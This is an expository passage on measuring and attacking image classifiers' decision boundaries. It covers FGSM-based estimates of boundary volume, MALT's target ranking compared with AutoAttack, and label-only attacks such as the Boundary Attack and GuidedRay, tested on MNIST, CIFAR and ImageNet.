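On a flat page, a strip that extends 0.01 to either side of a curve of length 10 has an area of about 0.2. Hermann Weyl published the full formula for such regions, called tubes, in 1939. Its corrections for curvature contain higher powers of the tube's radius ε, so they become negligible as the tube gets thinner.

To estimate the tube's volume, Burfitt and colleagues:

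1. choose a region of pixel space and draw 100,000 random points from it;
2. take one FGSM step of size ε from each point;
3. count the point as inside the tube if its label changes;
4. use the share of such points as the tube's share of the region.

The standard error from random sampling is at most 0.16 percentage points, however many pixels an image has. A grid would be infeasible, since even two values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ points for MNIST. FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, so apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound on the tube's volume.

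Burfitt and colleagues define three regions:

- the whole space of possible images, with every pixel between 0 and 1;
- the space around the training images, where each pixel can differ from a training image by up to δ;
- the space around boundary points between classes, which they find by taking two training images with different labels and bisecting the line between them ten times.

δ was 0.2 in most tests and 0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With δ = 0.2, a random point differs from its training image by a root mean square of about 29 levels, so the points "around the training images" include very noisy pictures.

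### Why one gradient is enough at short range

The values of ε range from 0.0003 to 0.003. Even the largest is less than one level on the 0 to 255 scale and about a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Curvature has little effect on steps this small. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, it cancelled 41% of the predicted fall in loss at a budget of 8 levels. The cancelled share is proportional to ε, so at 0.8 levels it would be about 4%. The networks also use ReLU units, which make them piecewise linear, and a short step is more likely to stay within one linear piece.

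The untargeted gradient weakens when the classifier is confident, but it also stays strong very close to a boundary, where two classes are nearly tied. For example, if the entries of the difference between the two logit gradients add up to 400 in absolute value, a point within 0.003 of the boundary has a logit gap of at most 1.2. The leading class then has at most about 77% of the probability.

Weyl's formula assumes L2 distance, while FGSM measures L∞ distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that this mismatch only multiplies every result by about the same constant, because the ratio of L2 to L∞ distance hardly varies for randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions. Their theorem gives an average ratio near 0.80, which cannot be right, since an L2 distance is never shorter than the corresponding L∞ distance. The theorem seems to be missing a factor of √n, where n is the number of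 input dimensions, so the ratio should be about 0.80√n, or 44 for CIFAR-10.

The argument still holds after this correction because it depends only on the ratio being constant. But a trained network's boundaries are not randomly oriented. If one network's gradients concentrate on fewer pixels than another's, the two networks will have different ratios and different measured volumes.

### Boundary volume and accuracy

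Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They varied the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and trained ten networks at each setting. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was smallest near the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy:

| Dataset and optimiser | Dropout rate with best test accuracy | Dropout rate with smallest volume |
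|---|---|---|
| MNIST, stochastic gradient descent | Highest tested | Highest tested |
| MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

In these networks, boundary volume was often smallest at a slightly lower dropout rate than the one that gave the best accuracy. Around the boundary points between classes, volume generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. The description of boundary volume in the paper's abstract as inversely proportional to accuracy is therefore too strong.

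Fully connected networks gave mixed results. On MNIST, the volume around the training images was again smallest near the best accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy was best where the volume between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy matched three dips in the volume between classes, but the measurements were noisy. Because each of the two volumes can rise or fall, a turning point in one of them is likely to lie near the best accuracy by chance.

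Vanishing gradients are the method's main weakness. When Burfitt and colleagues trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss, the gradient became tiny at many points far from the boundary, and software often rounded it to exactly zero, which stops FGSM from working. They found the attack much less effective away from the training data and recommended a different attack there. They also left out their results for the whole space of images because those results were too noisy to add much.

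Many of those zero gradients probably occur at points that are far from any boundary, since a very confident prediction usually means that no boundary is close. If the other classes share less than a ten-millionth of the probability, the logit gap is at least 16. A point with that gap could lie within 0.003 of a boundary only if the absolute values of the entries in the logit gradient difference added up to more than 5,000, which could happen in networks with very large logits.

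Comparing networks is riskier. Dropout and training length both affect a network's confidence, and in most of these experiments the networks with more dropout also trained for longer. Some of the differences in measured volume could therefore come from FGSM working better on some networks than on others. Running PGD from the same random points would show how many boundaries FGSM missed.

Targeted attacks could extend the method to estimate the volume of each of the 45 possible boundaries between pairs of classes. Burfitt and colleagues suggest targeted attacks only for checking that places where several boundaries meet take up little space.

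### One linear estimate for every class

The gradients at a single image can also give an estimated distance to every class boundary. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use these estimates to choose targets for an iterative attack. For a correctly classified image, the estimated L2 distance to the boundary with class k is

dₖ = (zₛ − zₖ) / ‖∇zₛ − ∇zₖ‖₂

This is DeepFool's estimate in L2 form, which divides the gap between the predicted class's logit and class k's logit by how fast that gap closes in the best direction. A class with a gap of 3 that closes at a rate of 1 has an estimated distance of 3. A class with a gap of 5 that closes at a rate of 4 has an estimated distance of 1.25, so MALT tries it first. AutoAttack ranks classes by their logits alone and would put the first class ahead.

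For a linear classifier, the smallest dₖ equals the distance to the nearest error. For each other class k, dₖ is only a lower bound on the distance to that class's region, because a third class can score higher at the nearest point where class k ties with the original class, as in the three-pixel example.

MALT computes the distance dₖ for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine classes with the smallest distances until one run succeeds. These distances use the L2 norm while the attacks have an L∞ budget, but the ranking should change little if the ratio between the L2 and L∞ distances is nearly the same for every class.

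Melamed and colleagues count the forward and backward passes for an image on which every attack fails:

| Component | MALT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking 100 classes | 100 | None |
| Untargeted Auto-PGD | None | 200 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, nine classes | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB, nine classes | None | 2,727 |
| Square, a black-box attack | None | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,900 | 9,727 |

In timed tests, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Both make nine targeted runs, which take the same amount of computation, but MALT chooses its targets better and so can skip AutoAttack's other three attacks. The speedup is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's early attacks break more of the images there, so it needs the later ones less often.

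The tests covered four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet models, all built to resist attacks. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on up to another 0.07% of the test images. On the ImageNet model Swin-L, MALT lowered accuracy to 59.84% and AutoAttack to 59.90%, a difference of three images out of 5,000. In two examples where only MALT succeeded, the target classes that worked had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so AutoAttack never tried them. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 gave the same accuracy on Swin-L.

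Melamed and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, where AutoAttack already targets every wrong class. A better ranking of those classes could save time by reaching a successful target sooner, but it would not add targets.

Within the perturbation budget, the gradient changed very little in random directions and more along the gradient itself. The average change was almost the same for ImageNet as for CIFAR-100, although ImageNet images have about 50 times as many pixels. The theory of random networks predicts that the change shrinks as the number of pixels grows, so these results only partly support it. All the models were defended, so the tests also don't show whether a single linear estimate ranks classes as well on undefended networks.

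### Probing with labels alone

A masked gradient can mislead FGSM, MALT and PGD alike. Label-only attacks avoid the problem because they use nothing except the classifier's top label. In the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, the search starts from an image that already has the target label, such as a real photograph of that class. It then moves towards the original image without leaving the target region:

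1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
2. If the label is still the target, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image only if it still has the target label.

Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay in the target region. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps, so their length adapts to the boundary's shape.

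Brendel and colleagues used the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 network designs as Carlini and Wagner, with 1,000 images from each dataset. They report median squared distances per pixel, which convert to these L2 distances on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 5.74 | 0.277 |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 1.84 | 0.133 |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 1.31 | 0.152 |
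| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 1.68 | 0.131 |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 1.94 | 0.304 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 2.26 | 0.318 |

Without using a gradient, the Boundary Attack found adversarial images much closer to the originals than FGSM did. In targeted attacks, its distances were within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10 and within 17% on MNIST. But on an ImageNet network it took an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

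Label-only attacks are most useful for checking a suspicious failure by another attack. Defensive distillation made FGSM fail again, but it raised the Boundary Attack's median distance only from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.131 to 0.200 on CIFAR-10, in line with Carlini and Wagner's results.

GuidedRay, the method that Yuan and colleagues built on their line experiment, searches along lines like those of a one-step attack. Every pixel changes by the same amount, but the signs come from an image of the target class instead of a gradient. GuidedRay makes copies of that image by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise, and classifies one point on the line that each copy defines. When the classifier gives one of these points the target label, GuidedRay bisects the line to find where it crosses the decision boundary. It then reverses the signs of blocks of pixels and keeps each change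 that brings the crossing closer.

With an L∞ limit of 0.03, GuidedRay reached a random target on an undefended network for 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. The best competing label-only attack reached 69.5% within 5,000. On an adversarially trained model, GuidedRay reached 5.7%. That low rate does not measure how far away the target regions are, because 5,000 queries also left 19% of targets unreached on the undefended network, even though iterative attacks usually reach every target on such networks.

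Yuan and colleagues report that on ImageNet the single-point test succeeds for 47.2% of lines based on a target-class image. This is hard to reconcile with their 200-point scan, which found the target class on only 10.1% of such lines. The scan clips pixels to valid values and the formula for the single-point test does not, which could explain the gap. If so, some of the target regions that the test finds lie outside the space of valid images.

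### Exact distances and distant boundaries

Even an image exactly on the boundary gives only an upper bound on the original image's distance to the boundary, because another part of the boundary may be closer. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes an attack that produces a boundary image at almost every step, and these images lie at different distances from the original. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended in two different places, both about equally far from the original.

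Checking an upper bound requires the exact distance. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares attack distances with exact distances on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using R² to measure how closely the two fit a linear relationship. An attack that always overestimates by 20% would have a perfect R² and still rank images correctly by their distance to the boundary, but one that finds the nearest boundary for some images and a more distant one for others would have a lower R² and could rank them incorrectly.

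Attacks also sample the boundary unevenly. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* identified 200 directions in which the CIFAR-10 boundary curves strongly near many different images. The part of an adversarial change along these directions was 0.60 to 0.64 times as long as the whole change, compared with 0.25 for random noise and about 0.10 for the difference between two images. Crossings found by attacks therefore give little information about the boundary in the many flatter directions.

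Most of pixel space lies far from any photograph, and boundaries there may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Liu and colleagues' maps are a reason not to extrapolate to those regions from measurements near a photograph. The five networks' boundaries nearly coincided close to the anemone fish photograph, but farther out the networks labelled the same images differently, and even the three ResNets differed from one another.
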